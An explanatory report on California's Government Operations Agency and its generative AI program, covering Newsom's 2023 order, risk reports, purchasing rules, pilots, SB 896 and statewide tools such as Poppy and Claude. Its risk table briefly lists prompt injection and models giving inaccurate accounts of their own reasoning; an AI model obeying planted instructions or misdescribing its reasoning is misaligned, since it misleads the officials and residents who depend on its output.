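# California's Government Operations Agency and the state's generative AI program

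## The agency, the 2023 executive order and the first risk report

The California Government Operations Agency (GovOps) is one of 11 cabinet-level agencies reporting to the governor of California. Its departments provide services to the rest of state government, such as computer systems, purchasing and personnel. Since September 2023, GovOps has also led the state's own use of generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Governor Gavin Newsom started that work with an executive order, and it has since grown to include purchasing rules, pilot projects and tools for state employees. In 2026, GovOps also took on a role in overseeing the companies that develop AI.

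### The agency and its leaders

GovOps says it oversees 14 departments, boards and offices with more than 23,000 employees. Four of these are responsible for most of the AI program. The California Department of Technology (CDT) sets technology policy and runs shared systems, the Department of General Services handles purchasing rules, the Department of Human Resources (CalHR) handles personnel policy and training, and the Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) builds digital services. The statutory list, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 12803.2*, also includes two large public pension funds and the Franchise Tax Board, which collects income tax, but these have little to do with the AI program.

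Under the technology provisions in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), CDT is part of GovOps, but the governor appoints its director, who reports directly to the governor on information technology. The GovOps secretary therefore coordinates the AI program without full authority over the department that does much of the technical work.

Amy Tong was secretary when the program began. She had run CDT from 2016 to 2021 and led GovOps through the first guidelines and pilots, according to StateScoop's *Amy Tong, California’s longtime public servant, leaves state government*. On February 28, 2025, Newsom replaced her with Nick Maduros, who had headed the state's Department of Tax and Fee Administration since 2017, as the California Governor's Office announced in *Governor Newsom appoints new Government Operations Secretary* (2025). Most of the program's rules were already written, so Maduros's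 task was to expand use of the tools. Tong stayed on as a senior counselor to Newsom until January 31, 2026.

Liana Bailey-Crimmins was CDT's director and the state chief information officer from 2022 until April 6, 2026, according to Industry Insider's *Bailey-Crimmins Joins e.Republic as a Senior Fellow* (2026). Her successor, Chris Given, had been GovOps's deputy secretary for technology and innovation since 2025. Before that, he led Direct File, the IRS's free tax filing service, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.29.2026* (2026).

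The chief technology officer, one level down, oversees the CDT office that supplies infrastructure, platforms and software support to state and local bodies. Jonathan Porat took the job in 2023 and worked on Poppy, a digital assistant for state employees. He left on April 21, 2026, two weeks after Bailey-Crimmins, as StateScoop reported in *California's chief technology officer stepped down*. Newsom named Ayushi Roy to the post on August 19, 2026. Roy had directed state and local technology work at 18F, a former federal digital services office, from 2019 to 2021, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces appointments 8.19.26* (2026). By then, the three officials who led the first phase had all left state government.

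### What the order could bind

Newsom signed *Executive Order N-12-23* (California Governor's Office, 2023) on September 6, 2023. In it, he repeatedly addresses agencies and departments "subject to my authority", a phrase that excludes the Legislature, the courts, separately elected officials such as the Attorney General, and the University of California, which has its own standing under the state constitution. A governor's order also cannot override a statute or appropriate money. Under a standard clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state in court, so a resident who got wrong information from a state chatbot could not sue on the basis of the order, and neither could an employee whose department skipped the training.

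The order also placed no duty on AI companies. It could affect them only through contracts. If every department must include certain AI terms in its contracts, vendors have to accept those terms to make a sale. The law firm Baker Botts, in *California publishes executive order on AI* (2026), described Newsom's later order on AI purchasing similarly, saying that it is unenforceable in itself but directs agencies to take steps that will bind companies.

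### The order, directive by directive

When he signed the order, Newsom described the state as "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California*). The order set a schedule of studies, rules and trials running to January 2025. The table compares that schedule with the delivery dates in the California Government Operations Agency's list of milestones, *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, and its *Press Releases*; the State of California's *Reports* page; and, for contract terms, the California Department of General Services' *Updated General Provisions to Incorporate GenAI Contract Terms* (2025).

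| Part | Task | Responsible bodies | Deadline | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report on beneficial uses and risks | GovOps, CDT, ODI, Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development | November 5, 2023 (60 days) | November 21, 2023 |
| 2 | Analysis of threats to energy infrastructure, and a strategy for other infrastructure | Two centers in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), with CDT, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol | March 2024 | Work continuing in September 2024; not on the public lists |
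| 3a | Guidelines for purchasing, use and training | GovOps, General Services, CDT, California Cybersecurity Integration Center | January 2024 | March 21, 2024 |
| 3b | Guidelines on effects on vulnerable communities | GovOps, CDT, ODI | July 2024 | December 2024 |
| 3c | New terms for project approval, purchasing and contracts | GovOps, General Services, CDT | January 2025 | February 2025 |
| 3d | Inventory of high-risk uses | All agencies under the governor; CDT administers it | November 5, 2023 (60 days) | Not on the public lists |
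| 3e | Consider where generative AI could improve operations | All agencies under the governor | None | Continuing duty |
| 3f | "Sandboxes", test environments for pilots | CDT | March 2024 | Not on the public lists |
| 3g | Consider pilot projects | All agencies under the governor | July 2024 | First vendor partnerships, May 9, 2024 |
| 4 | Consult the Legislature, employee organizations and affected communities | GovOps and five other bodies | None | Continuing duty |
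| 5a | Training for state workers | GovOps, CDT, CalHR, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | July 2024 | Workforce report, July 2024 |
| 5b | Criteria for judging effects on the workforce | GovOps, CalHR, Labor and Workforce Development Agency | January 1, 2025 | July 2025 |
| 6 | Partnership with UC Berkeley and Stanford; joint summit | Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, with GovOps | 2024 | Partnership in place by September 2024; the state also hosted a summit |
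| 7 | Legal review of effects on each agency's regulations | Agencies' legal counsel | None | Not on the public lists |

Every rulebook or study in the table with a fixed deadline and a known publication date came out late, except the July 2024 workforce report. The delays ranged from 16 days for the first report to about six months for the workforce criteria, which is not dramatic for a program of this size. But because 3b was late, the state signed its first pilot partnerships seven months before departments had guidelines on how the tools might affect vulnerable communities. The blanks in the table are harder to interpret, since a missing entry on a GovOps web page is weak evidence that CDT never built a sandbox or that no legal review took place.

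In 3e and 3g, Newsom told agencies only to "consider" purchases and pilots, so a department that considered them and declined had complied. The strongest requirement for evidence is in 3g, which required pilots to measure whether the tool improved residents' access to services and helped employees do their jobs.

### The November 2023 report

On November 21, 2023, GovOps published its first report under the order, *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (Los Angeles Times, *California examines benefits, risks of using artificial intelligence in state government*, 2023). The report begins by distinguishing generative AI from what it calls conventional AI.

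The difference lies partly in training and partly in output. Developers of a conventional system usually train it for one job on structured data, and it returns a score or a label, such as whether a claim looks fraudulent or an image shows a crack. Testers can then count how often it was right. A generative system starts from a foundation model, a very large general-purpose model that developers train on data that can span much of the internet. A text model learns by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a passage, and it answers a request by producing a likely continuation. This basic procedure doesn't check whether the answer is true, so the model can write a false statement as fluently as a correct one, an error usually called hallucination. The same request can also produce different answers on different days, and people have to read the answers to judge them.

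GovOps does not fully separate conventional AI from generative AI. It gives fraud detection as an example of conventional AI, and a few pages later suggests using generative AI to detect fraud in tax filings.

It sorts the beneficial uses into six classes:

- summarizing and classifying material, such as public comments on a policy
- tailoring services, for instance by finding people who claim a tax credit and might want job training
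- communicating in more languages and formats, including braille and captions
- writing and explaining software, including the conversion of old COBOL programs into modern languages
- finding patterns in complex data, such as network logs or drone images of infrastructure
- reducing environmental impact, for example through better routes for buses and waste trucks

Route planning is the least convincing of these. It is a well-defined optimization problem, and by GovOps's own definitions it looks like a job for conventional software.

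To classify risks, GovOps took seven categories from the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and added an eighth for workers. Within each category, it separated risks that generative AI shares with older AI, risks that it amplifies, and risks that are new. Amplified risks also exist in older systems, but generative AI makes them worse, for example because the tools are cheaper, faster or open to more people. New risks come from the ability to generate high-quality text, images, audio and video.

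| Area | Amplified | New |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Models that go out of date; vendors' unannounced updates | Hallucination; decline when models train on AI-generated data |
| Safety | Misuse in housing, employment, health care or criminal justice | Help with designing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; manipulation of people's beliefs |
| Accountability and transparency | Undisclosed AI inside a vendor's product | Sources that nobody can trace; unclear liability for harmful content |
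| Security and resiliency | Corrupted training data; theft of personal data through a model's outputs | Prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack a model |
| Explainability | Larger, more opaque models | Users who mistake a model's account of its reasoning for its actual reasoning |
| Privacy | Personal data that is hard to erase from a model | Recreating or inventing private details; fake likenesses of real people |
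| Fairness | Discriminatory recommendations | Stereotypes in generated content; weaker results outside English and other well-documented languages |
| Workforce | Job displacement in some industries | None |

The report's evidence comes from a review of other people's work. Staff consulted researchers, industry and community groups and compiled a long bibliography, with papers on hallucination, biased outputs and models' inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. The division of risks into shared, amplified and new came from an IBM ethics framework. The economic figures, also secondhand, are a Goldman Sachs warning that generative AI could affect 300 million jobs worldwide and a market estimate of $42.6 billion for 2023. GovOps did not estimate time saved, error rates or cost for its use cases, and it gave the risk categories "in no particular order or weight". Its list of new safety risks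 includes both weapons design and accidental profanity. This level of detail was probably all anyone could manage in a first survey lasting a few weeks, but a department head could not use the report to decide which risk to spend money on first.

Translation shows both the benefits and the risks of generative AI. Suppose a department wants its food-assistance form in Hmong. With a model's help, people who read Hmong could get the form sooner, and perhaps get forms that the state would never have paid to translate. But the model may hallucinate, producing a smooth sentence with the wrong income limit, and it tends to perform worse in languages with less training data. It may also miss cultural nuance. GovOps therefore describes the tool as help for expert translators and asks for quality control before anything reaches the public. That review needs a fluent reader, though, and fluent staff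 are often scarce in the languages that models handle worst, so the savings may be smallest for the languages that most need translation.

The example also shows a limit in how GovOps grades risk. GovOps suggests light monitoring for low-risk systems and short comparisons of work with and without the tool for moderate-risk ones. For high-risk systems, it calls for testing before release, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), then continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal decisions. It identifies high-risk systems using a state law on automated decision systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That definition would probably not cover an error in a translated form, because the form makes no decision, even if the error harmed an eligible family by persuading them not to apply.

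GovOps also set interim rules for staff. Staff could use only state-provided tools on approved equipment and could not enter state or residents' data into free public services such as ChatGPT. They had to disclose AI-generated content, check it for accuracy and paraphrase it rather than copy it word for word. GovOps called a human reviewer "critical" for any AI-supported work that ends in a decision on eligibility for a program or benefits.

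GovOps promised to update its findings regularly. The state's public reports page still lists only the November 2023 version.

### The analysis of critical infrastructure

Newsom ordered the security agencies to study, separately from that report, how the use of generative AI could threaten California's energy infrastructure. Two centers within Cal OES, one for cybersecurity and one for threat assessment, were to do this with CDT, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol by March 2024. They had to include threats that could cause mass casualties or environmental emergencies, and to draw up a strategy for studying other kinds of infrastructure.

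Newsom was to receive the results in a classified briefing. The agencies also had to make public recommendations on how to test and monitor systems for unintended behavior and how to keep them under effective human control, but only "where appropriate" and without revealing classified information.

Little about the first risk report is public. In September 2024, six months after the deadline, Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 896 Signing Message* that Cal OES had been analyzing energy risks with companies that build the most advanced models, and had brought power providers together to share threats and security strategies. He told Cal OES to do the same for water, then for communications. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024) repeats this without naming the companies or giving a finding. Neither GovOps's list of milestones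 nor the state's reports page includes public recommendations.

There are good reasons to keep a list of weak points in the power grid secret, but they apply much less to general advice on testing and human control, the part Newsom had asked the agencies to publish. The law he signed that day, SB 896, made the analysis a statutory duty but did little for public access. According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65*, the governor receives the analysis, and the Legislature receives an annual "high-level summary". The statute sets no deadline for the analysis itself, which Cal OES performs "as appropriate". According to the California Governor's Office (2026), the state announced a program in August 2026 to help Cal OES and its partners detect cyber threats to essential services sooner and share information about them.

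### How the order compares with others

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, eight weeks after Newsom signed his. Both orders covered the government's own use of AI, but Biden's was far broader and also addressed civil rights, immigration, competition and the safety of the most powerful models. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to make private developers report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while Newsom's order placed no comparable requirement on companies.

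Other governors stayed closer to Newsom's model. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an order two weeks after Newsom that set principles for generative AI in state agencies and created a governing board. In October 2023 Phil Murphy of New Jersey set up a task force to study AI and make recommendations. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia ordered AI standards for state agencies in January 2024 and added guidelines for schools. Like Newsom, all three relied on their authority over the executive branch.

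President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued, which ended the reporting duty. Murphy and Youngkin left office in January 2026, so their successors could decide whether to keep their orders. Newsom's successor will have the same choice when his term ends in January 2027, but SB 896 put several of the order's requirements into state code, where a governor can't revoke them by executive order: the infrastructure analysis, updates to the 2023 report, the legal reviews and the duty to consider purchases. That section of the code doesn't include the order's directives on staff training or vulnerable communities.

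## Purchasing rules, staff training and the first pilots, 2024 to 2025

On March 21, 2024, GovOps released guidelines for buying generative AI and a step-by-step toolkit for the process. CDT, General Services, CalHR and ODI helped write both (California Government Operations Agency, *California releases GenAI guidelines*, 2024). The State of California (2024) described the guidelines as interim and planned to publish a final policy in 2025, after testing them on real purchases. Departments had to consult CDT about every generative AI purchase until July 1, 2024, and only about moderate-risk or high-risk purchases after that.

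### Buying a tool, step by step

Every department had to put an executive, usually its chief information officer, in charge of monitoring generative AI, send executives and purchasing staff to training, and review its rules on acceptable use. These duties applied even to departments with no interest in AI, because vendors were adding it to ordinary software. The guidelines called a purchase incidental if a department bought something else and generative AI came with it, and intentional if the department set out to buy generative AI. For an intentional purchase, the department also had to involve the employees who would use the tool, test it before launch and set up a team to keep evaluating it.

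Suppose that in the fall of 2024 a department wants software that searches its public manuals and drafts answers for its call center staff. This is an intentional purchase. The department first writes down the problem, such as long calls and inconsistent answers, and explains why generative AI would solve it better than alternatives such as an improved search engine.

The chief information officer then rates the risk on a form, the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2024). The rating depends on what data the tool handles and what people do with its output. Spam filters and grammar checkers are low risk. Chatbots and text for public use are moderate risk. Tools that process confidential information or help decide a resident's benefits are high risk. The call center tool would probably be moderate risk, because it draws on public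 manuals but its answers reach the public. If staff typed callers' account details into it, the tool would become high risk. CDT also treats a tool as high risk if the department has skipped the privacy assessment.

A department can go ahead on its own with a low-risk tool. For the call center tool, it must consult CDT before inviting bids. It must also write a plan to reduce the risks and confirm that the tool meets a list of mandatory controls. These require, among other things, that a person check the output, that the data stay in the United States, and that the vendor not use the state's data to train its commercial models. The department must also be able to provide the same level of service if the tool fails, so it has to keep staff who can answer questions without it.

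The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) gave departments until April 30, 2024, to put a generative AI disclosure clause in every solicitation, including those unrelated to computers. In the fall of 2024, bidders that used generative AI also had to fill in the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024). They had to name the model and its owner, describe the product and its intended use, and explain how the system would avoid harming decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and health care. A vendor that concealed its use of AI risked disqualification and could lose the contract.

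Disclosure also helps departments catch incidental purchases of generative AI. If a department were buying a phone system and the leading bidder disclosed that its product automatically summarized calls, the chief information officer would have to rate that feature before the department awarded the contract.

For riskier tools, the California Department of Technology adds its *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) to the contract. Under these terms, answers that the tool generates from employees' prompts count as state data. The state can see security logs free of charge and can audit the training data and the output. The vendor must use "suitable metrics" to track how accurate, relevant and biased the output is, and share the results on request. The provisions set no minimum accuracy, so a department that wants one has to negotiate it separately.

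Once the tool is running, a contract manager checks its answers for errors, invented content and bias, with help from a colleague trained in generative AI. If the vendor adds or modifies AI features, the department must reassess the risk. Staff also record the purchase in FI$Cal, the state's accounting system, with a description that begins with "GenAI".

The State of California's toolkit treats completed risk forms and vendor factsheets as confidential, so residents and journalists can't check whether a department rated a tool correctly.

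### What changed in 2025

The California Department of General Services abolished the factsheet in 2025, according to its *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025). Bidders now notify the state in writing if they are selling generative AI, or if they plan to use it for work that "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or performance of the contract. This spares vendors some paperwork, but bidders are the first to judge what is material, so a consultant who considers AI-drafted text immaterial may not disclose it.

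The state also narrowed its reporting rules. In March 2024, it told departments to send CDT an inventory of all their uses of generative AI, intentional and incidental. By February 2025, the California State Administrative Manual required them to list only high-risk uses, and to submit that list only when CDT asked for it.

In 2024, the California Department of Technology's risk form covered only new purchases. The newer version, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), also applies to contract renewals, systems that departments build themselves and free products into which staff enter state data. It grades each tool on its data, its use and the damage a security breach could do, and the highest of the three grades becomes the overall rating.

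### A gap in the rules

All these rules apply only to generative AI. *If California government wants to use AI, it will have to follow these new rules*, an article by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, describes a case they would not have covered. During an earlier crackdown on fraud, the state's Employment Development Department denied more than 600,000 unemployment claims after it began using an identity verification service and a fraud detection algorithm, which was conventional AI. Grant Fergusson, a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, called the episode "a perfect example of everything that's wrong with AI in government", but he credited California with being among the first states to write AI purchasing rules.

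Tong replied that the guidelines wouldn't have stopped the wrongful flagging of claims, but that this didn't make them weak. Porat compared the state's work to a book, with the purchasing rules as the introduction and later work on marginalized communities, the workforce and training as the chapters.

Tong's point is reasonable, since rules for one technology can be sound without covering another. Porat's answer is less convincing because the chapters he listed were also about generative AI. A fraud detection algorithm would fall under a separate 2023 law, which requires the state to list its high-risk automated decision systems but does not set rules for buying them.

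### How the state chose its pilots

GovOps began looking for pilots before it had finished the guidelines. It used the Request for Innovative Ideas, a purchasing method California adopted in 2019. A department describes a problem and companies propose solutions in short concept papers, whereas in a normal purchase they bid to supply a product the department has specified. Caltrans, the state transportation department, published the first two problem statements on January 4, 2024 (California Government Operations Agency, *Exploring How GenAI Could Reduce Traffic, Keep Drivers Safer*, 2024). Three more followed, from the tax department, the health and human services agency and the public health department.

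On May 9, 2024, the state signed agreements with five companies. Each would receive $1 per trial and have six months to test its idea in a sandbox, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024). The California Department of Technology (CDT) ran the sandbox, which was separate from live state systems, and the companies used publicly available data. CDT was to check accuracy, security and privacy during the trials, and the Office of Data and Innovation was to help assess any agreements that followed.

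Maduros, then head of the tax department, told reporters that if the technology didn't help the public, "we're out a dollar" (Newsday). The trials also took staff time, and officials had no estimate of what the tools would cost afterward. But departments could reject a product after paying very little for it. In four of the five pilots, the state signed with two companies at the start, so staff could also compare two approaches to the same problem.

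Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced on April 29, 2025, that three of the pilots had led to contracts (*Governor Newsom deploys first-in-the-nation GenAI technologies to improve efficiency in state government*). The California Government Operations Agency's contract list shows that Smartling, a translation company, had joined the language pilot after the first agreements.

| Pilot | Department | Companies tested | Contract announced in April 2025 |
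|---|---|---|---|
| Highway congestion | Caltrans | Accenture, Deloitte | Accenture, with OpenAI technology on Microsoft's Azure |
| Pedestrian and cyclist safety | Caltrans | Deloitte, INRIX | Deloitte, with Google's Gemini |
| Tax call center | Department of Tax and Fee Administration | Ignyte, SymSoft | SymSoft, with Anthropic's Claude |
| Language access | Health and Human Services Agency | Accenture, Smartling | None |
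| Health facility inspections | Department of Public Health | Accenture, Ignyte | None |

### What the pilots found

The 2023 order required pilots to measure the benefit to residents as well as to employees, but the published results are almost entirely about employees.

Caltrans wanted help finding the causes of congestion on a highway system with more than 52,000 lane miles. Accenture's tool, Traffic Mobility Insights, went into production in August 2025. It combines seven statewide traffic systems with nearly 1,500 policy and operational documents, and engineers can ask it questions in plain English. *From Hours to Minutes*, an award entry published by NASCIO, an association of state technology chiefs, reports that the tool cut the time needed to analyze a highway corridor from hours to minutes and detected delays at individual monitoring stations with 95% accuracy.

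Faster analysis is useful, but Caltrans would have to act on it and compare delays before and after to show that traffic moves faster. The 95% figure is also weak evidence for generative AI in particular, because conventional software can detect delays from sensor readings too.

For the second pilot, Caltrans asked companies to investigate near misses and find places where pedestrians and cyclists were at risk. Deloitte's tool, Road Safety Insights, draws on more than 30 datasets, including crash records and road conditions. It went into production in November 2025, and in its first two weeks, engineers across all 12 Caltrans districts used it to produce 560 draft digests for safety investigations. According to the same award entry, each digest had previously taken 20 to 30 hours.

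Taken at face value, that is a saving of 11,200 to 16,800 hours, or five to eight years of work for one full-time employee. The real saving is probably smaller, because engineers still have to check the drafts and Caltrans might never have prepared so many by hand. There is no published figure for how many of the 560 sites proved dangerous or how many Caltrans has since made safer.

The status of the two tools was unclear for a while. In October 2025, two months after the first launch, a California Transportation Commission (2025) document still described both as pilots. NASCIO (2026) reports that Caltrans started both within its existing budgets, then requested more money for 2026–27 to expand them.

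The tax department's problem was the time its call center staff spent searching for answers. In 2022–23, they handled more than 660,000 calls, 17,000 emails and 127,000 chat messages, according to the State of California's *Call center productivity project*. SymSoft's tool uses Claude to search more than 16,000 pages of reference material and help staff answer callers' questions. Taxpayers don't deal with the AI directly.

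The only published accuracy figures come from an internal report dated December 2024. A trade publication obtained the report, and Tax Notes' *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI* (2025) describes it. Accuracy fell by 6 percent in the first phase of testing and rose by 4 percent in the second. These are changes, so they don't show how often the tool was right. If the second phase started from where the first ended, accuracy finished slightly below its original level.

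Employees who tested the tool also worried that newer colleagues would not recognize wrong answers. That is a serious problem for a system that relies on human checking, since inexperienced staff are the most likely to need the tool.

Newsom's office announced that the pilot had reduced the average time needed per inquiry, but gave no figure. It hoped to avoid some of the disruption of peak filing periods, when the department temporarily moves 280 employees to the call center. SymSoft's one-year contract was worth up to $444,600, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025). That is about 55 cents per inquiry at 2022–23 volumes, so even a small saving in staff time could cover the cost. The accuracy of the answers matters more, because a business that follows bad tax advice may end up owing money.

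The language access pilot dealt most directly with residents' access to services. The Health and Human Services Agency wanted to help the roughly one in five Californians with limited English find and use public benefits. The pilot was not among the three that led to contracts in April 2025, and the state's *California is the home of GenAI* describes the idea as still under investigation. The state has published no results for this pilot or the one on health facility inspections.

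In December 2024, before announcing any contracts from the first round, the state opened a second. The State of California's *California advances GenAI projects to streamline state work* (2024) invited ideas on housing, budget work and jobs, again for $1 per trial.

### Training and the unions

The guidelines recommended training staff in three phases. Executives would go first, with legal, labor and privacy specialists, so they could spot problems early. Program staff and technical experts would follow, and then everyone else, ideally before their department introduced a tool. Purchasing officials could take a separate course starting March 29, 2024. Training was mandatory for executives and purchasing teams but only recommended for most other employees.

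CalHR released its first course for state employees in 2024. The State of California's *Latest news* called it the largest such effort by any state. In July 2024, GovOps published *Building a GenAI Ready State Workforce*, a report on preparing employees for generative AI.

In the Los Angeles Times' *California wants to reduce traffic. The Newsom administration thinks AI can help* (2024), Transportation Secretary Toks Omishakin predicted that generative AI would change jobs but not eliminate them entirely. When Newsom announced the contracts in April 2025, Susan Rodriguez, chief negotiator for SEIU Local 1000, a large union of state employees, said that technology "should lift workers up, not push them out". She asked for strong safeguards and a real voice for workers in how the state develops and uses AI tools.

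The state responded partly through procedure. The guidelines told departments to assess effects on the workforce and involve the employees who would use a tool. In August 2025, CDT added to its risk form a declaration by the chief information officer that the department's labor relations officer has received and reviewed the form. This review gives the department a chance to notice when a tool might change working conditions. But the labor relations officer works for management and the form is confidential, so the declaration doesn't give the union the voice it asked for.

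### The summit and the education agreements

In May 2024, Newsom, UC Berkeley and Stanford co-hosted the summit that the 2023 order had called for. People from universities, industry, government and civil society discussed how the state should use generative AI.

In August 2024, Newsom and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed an agreement to train students, educators and workers in AI, support job creation and apply AI to problems facing Californians. Newsom's office has described these aims in general terms, without saying how much money, equipment or teaching either side would provide. In August 2025, Newsom announced further agreements with Google, Adobe, IBM and Microsoft. The companies offered free courses and software and gained access to many future customers through the state's schools and colleges.

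### SB 896 and notice to the public

On September 29, 2024, Newsom signed Senator Bill Dodd's SB 896, formally the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (California Legislature, 2024). Much of the law repeats duties from the 2023 order, but it also added a disclosure requirement. When a department uses generative AI to communicate directly with someone about government services or benefits, it must disclose that AI generated the communication and explain how to reach a human employee.

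A letter or email must display the notice prominently at the start. A chatbot or video must display it throughout, and an audio message must include it at the beginning and end.

A state chatbot that answers questions about benefits clearly falls under this rule. The tax call center probably doesn't, because the caller talks to an employee, even if that employee relies on an answer from Claude. The law sets no penalty for leaving out the notice and doesn't require any agency to check for it.

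SB 896 gave unions a limited right to be heard. When CDT updates the 2023 risk report, it must consult organizations that represent state employees, along with academics and industry experts, but only "as appropriate".

Legislators amended SB 896 five times between April and August 2024. The version they passed mentions training students and recruiting AI specialists only in its opening findings, which impose no duties. The findings also encourage agencies to consider regulating other automated decision systems, but every binding section is limited to generative AI. The law therefore does not cover a fraud detection algorithm like the one used on unemployment claims, and neither did the purchasing guidelines.

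## Statewide tools and the count of high-risk systems, 2025 to 2026

Each 2024 pilot addressed one department's problem. In 2025 and 2026, the state added tools that any department could buy and others that residents could use directly. CDT also began reporting to the Legislature on automated systems that help decide matters such as parole and unemployment benefits.

### Poppy, an assistant for state employees

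The California Department of Technology (CDT) built Poppy, a chat assistant for state employees, and started a free trial on September 29, 2025. Each department could enroll up to 100 people, according to CDT's *Poppy Pilot*. When the trial ended on June 30, 2026, about 2,700 employees in roughly 70 departments had used Poppy.

Poppy combines ten commercial language models in one platform, according to GovTech's *CDT's AI Assistant, Poppy, Goes Mainstream*. Staff use it for tasks such as drafting documents and researching policy. According to the California Department of Technology (CDT)'s launch announcement, *Poppy* (2026), the platform draws on CA.gov pages and uses the open internet only when an employee asks it to. It also detects personal information automatically, and CDT does not allow anyone to train models on what departments enter. These limits protect residents but probably rule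 out much casework, because a caseworker can't simply paste in someone's file.

Departments have had to pay for Poppy since July 1, 2026. They can pay $8 per user per month or commit to a fixed $7,500 to $50,000 per month for a shared pool, and heavy use costs extra. *Rate Adjustments* (2026), from the California Department of Technology, projects costs of $3.0 million and revenue of $1.9 million in 2026–27, then a small surplus the year after. If every department paid by the user, Poppy would need about 31,000 users to cover each month's costs, more than eleven times the number in the trial.

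The same document describes Poppy as needing no budget request. This seems inconsistent with *Poppy*, a $1 million budget request from the California Department of Technology (CDT) that went to the Legislature in May 2026. CDT rated Poppy as moderate risk. It has announced that trial users saved time on high-volume tasks, without giving a figure.

### Claude at half price

On June 29, 2026, two days before Poppy's statewide release, Newsom announced an agreement with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude. State departments, cities and counties can buy Claude at a 50% discount per seat, and Anthropic provides free training and technical help. *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership, providing Anthropic tools to state agencies* (Governor of California, 2026) lists existing uses of Claude, including customer service at the Department of Motor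 Vehicles and finding and patching flaws in state software at CDT and Cal OES.

Maxwell (2026) noted in *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools* that the state gave no estimate of costs or savings. Poppy also offers Claude, so departments can now pay for Anthropic's models in two ways.

Departments buy Claude through a new set of statewide contracts for low-risk office work. Under the California Department of Technology (CDT) document *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*, departments still clear low-risk uses themselves, and CDT reviews riskier ones. CDT encourages local governments to assess the risk but does not require it.

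This is a sensible way to avoid months of paperwork for a writing aid, but an employee could use the same Claude account to fix grammar and to summarize a benefits file. The department has to notice the change in risk itself, since CDT never sees the low-risk forms.

### Executive Order N-5-26

The federal government was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk when California signed the agreement, according to The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026). In *Executive Order N-5-26*, dated March 30, 2026, Governor Newsom had already directed CDT's chief information security officer to review any new federal designation of a company as a supply-chain risk. If the officer finds the designation improper, CDT and General Services must issue guidance so that departments can keep buying from the company. The officer may also review other federal purchasing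 restrictions.

The order doesn't name a company, but Anthropic is the obvious case. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's article *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). State guidance can clarify what state rules allow California departments to do, but it can't change federal rules.

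Newsom also told CDT and General Services to recommend certifications in which companies seeking state contracts would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. GovOps had to recommend changes to the rules on suspending contractors, so that the state would avoid companies that courts have found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A court finding is a high bar for exclusion, since a company that settled every lawsuit before judgment would presumably stay eligible.

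These recommendations were due within 120 days, by July 28, 2026. GovOps and its departments had the same deadline to give staff access to vetted AI tools, expand training, publish a toolkit on collecting less personal data, and pilot a website that organizes services by life event. The Claude agreement and Poppy's release met the deadline for staff access. The website pilot, AskCA, opened to public testers six weeks late. It is unclear whether GovOps finished the toolkit on time or what it recommended on contractors. The order requires only that the recommendations go to the governor.

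### Permits, public comments and AskCA

Two of the tools for residents grew out of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires. In July 2025, the state and philanthropic partners launched a test version of eCheck, software from the company Archistar intended to speed up rebuilding permits, according to the Governor of California (2025). It runs automated checks on building plans before the official review. Los Angeles City and County both tried it. Faster permits alone would not show that eCheck worked, because the city and county also opened one-stop permit centers and offered pre-approved house designs, and the county added staff.

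ODI's Engaged California is an online platform where residents comment on a public problem and then discuss possible solutions. For its first project, ODI asked people affected by the Los Angeles fires to rate ten topics and write comments between March and May 16, 2025. Staff used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for themes. They worded their prompts in several ways and focused on answers that recurred, according to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*.

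Policy, disaster relief and community leaders then used generative AI to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options, which participants discussed and voted on. Burying power lines ranked first, with average support of 92%. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports 3,977 votes, or about 209 per option, from people who chose to take part. It also lists government responses to each priority, but some came before the vote. Newsom signed his order to speed up power line burial in March 2025, when residents were only starting to comment.

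Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, praised the project as timely and civil. He also wrote that brief written exchanges generally can't resolve complex tradeoffs, and called for more representative recruitment and independent evaluation. Weinberg is a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, one of the project's partners, so his review is not independent.

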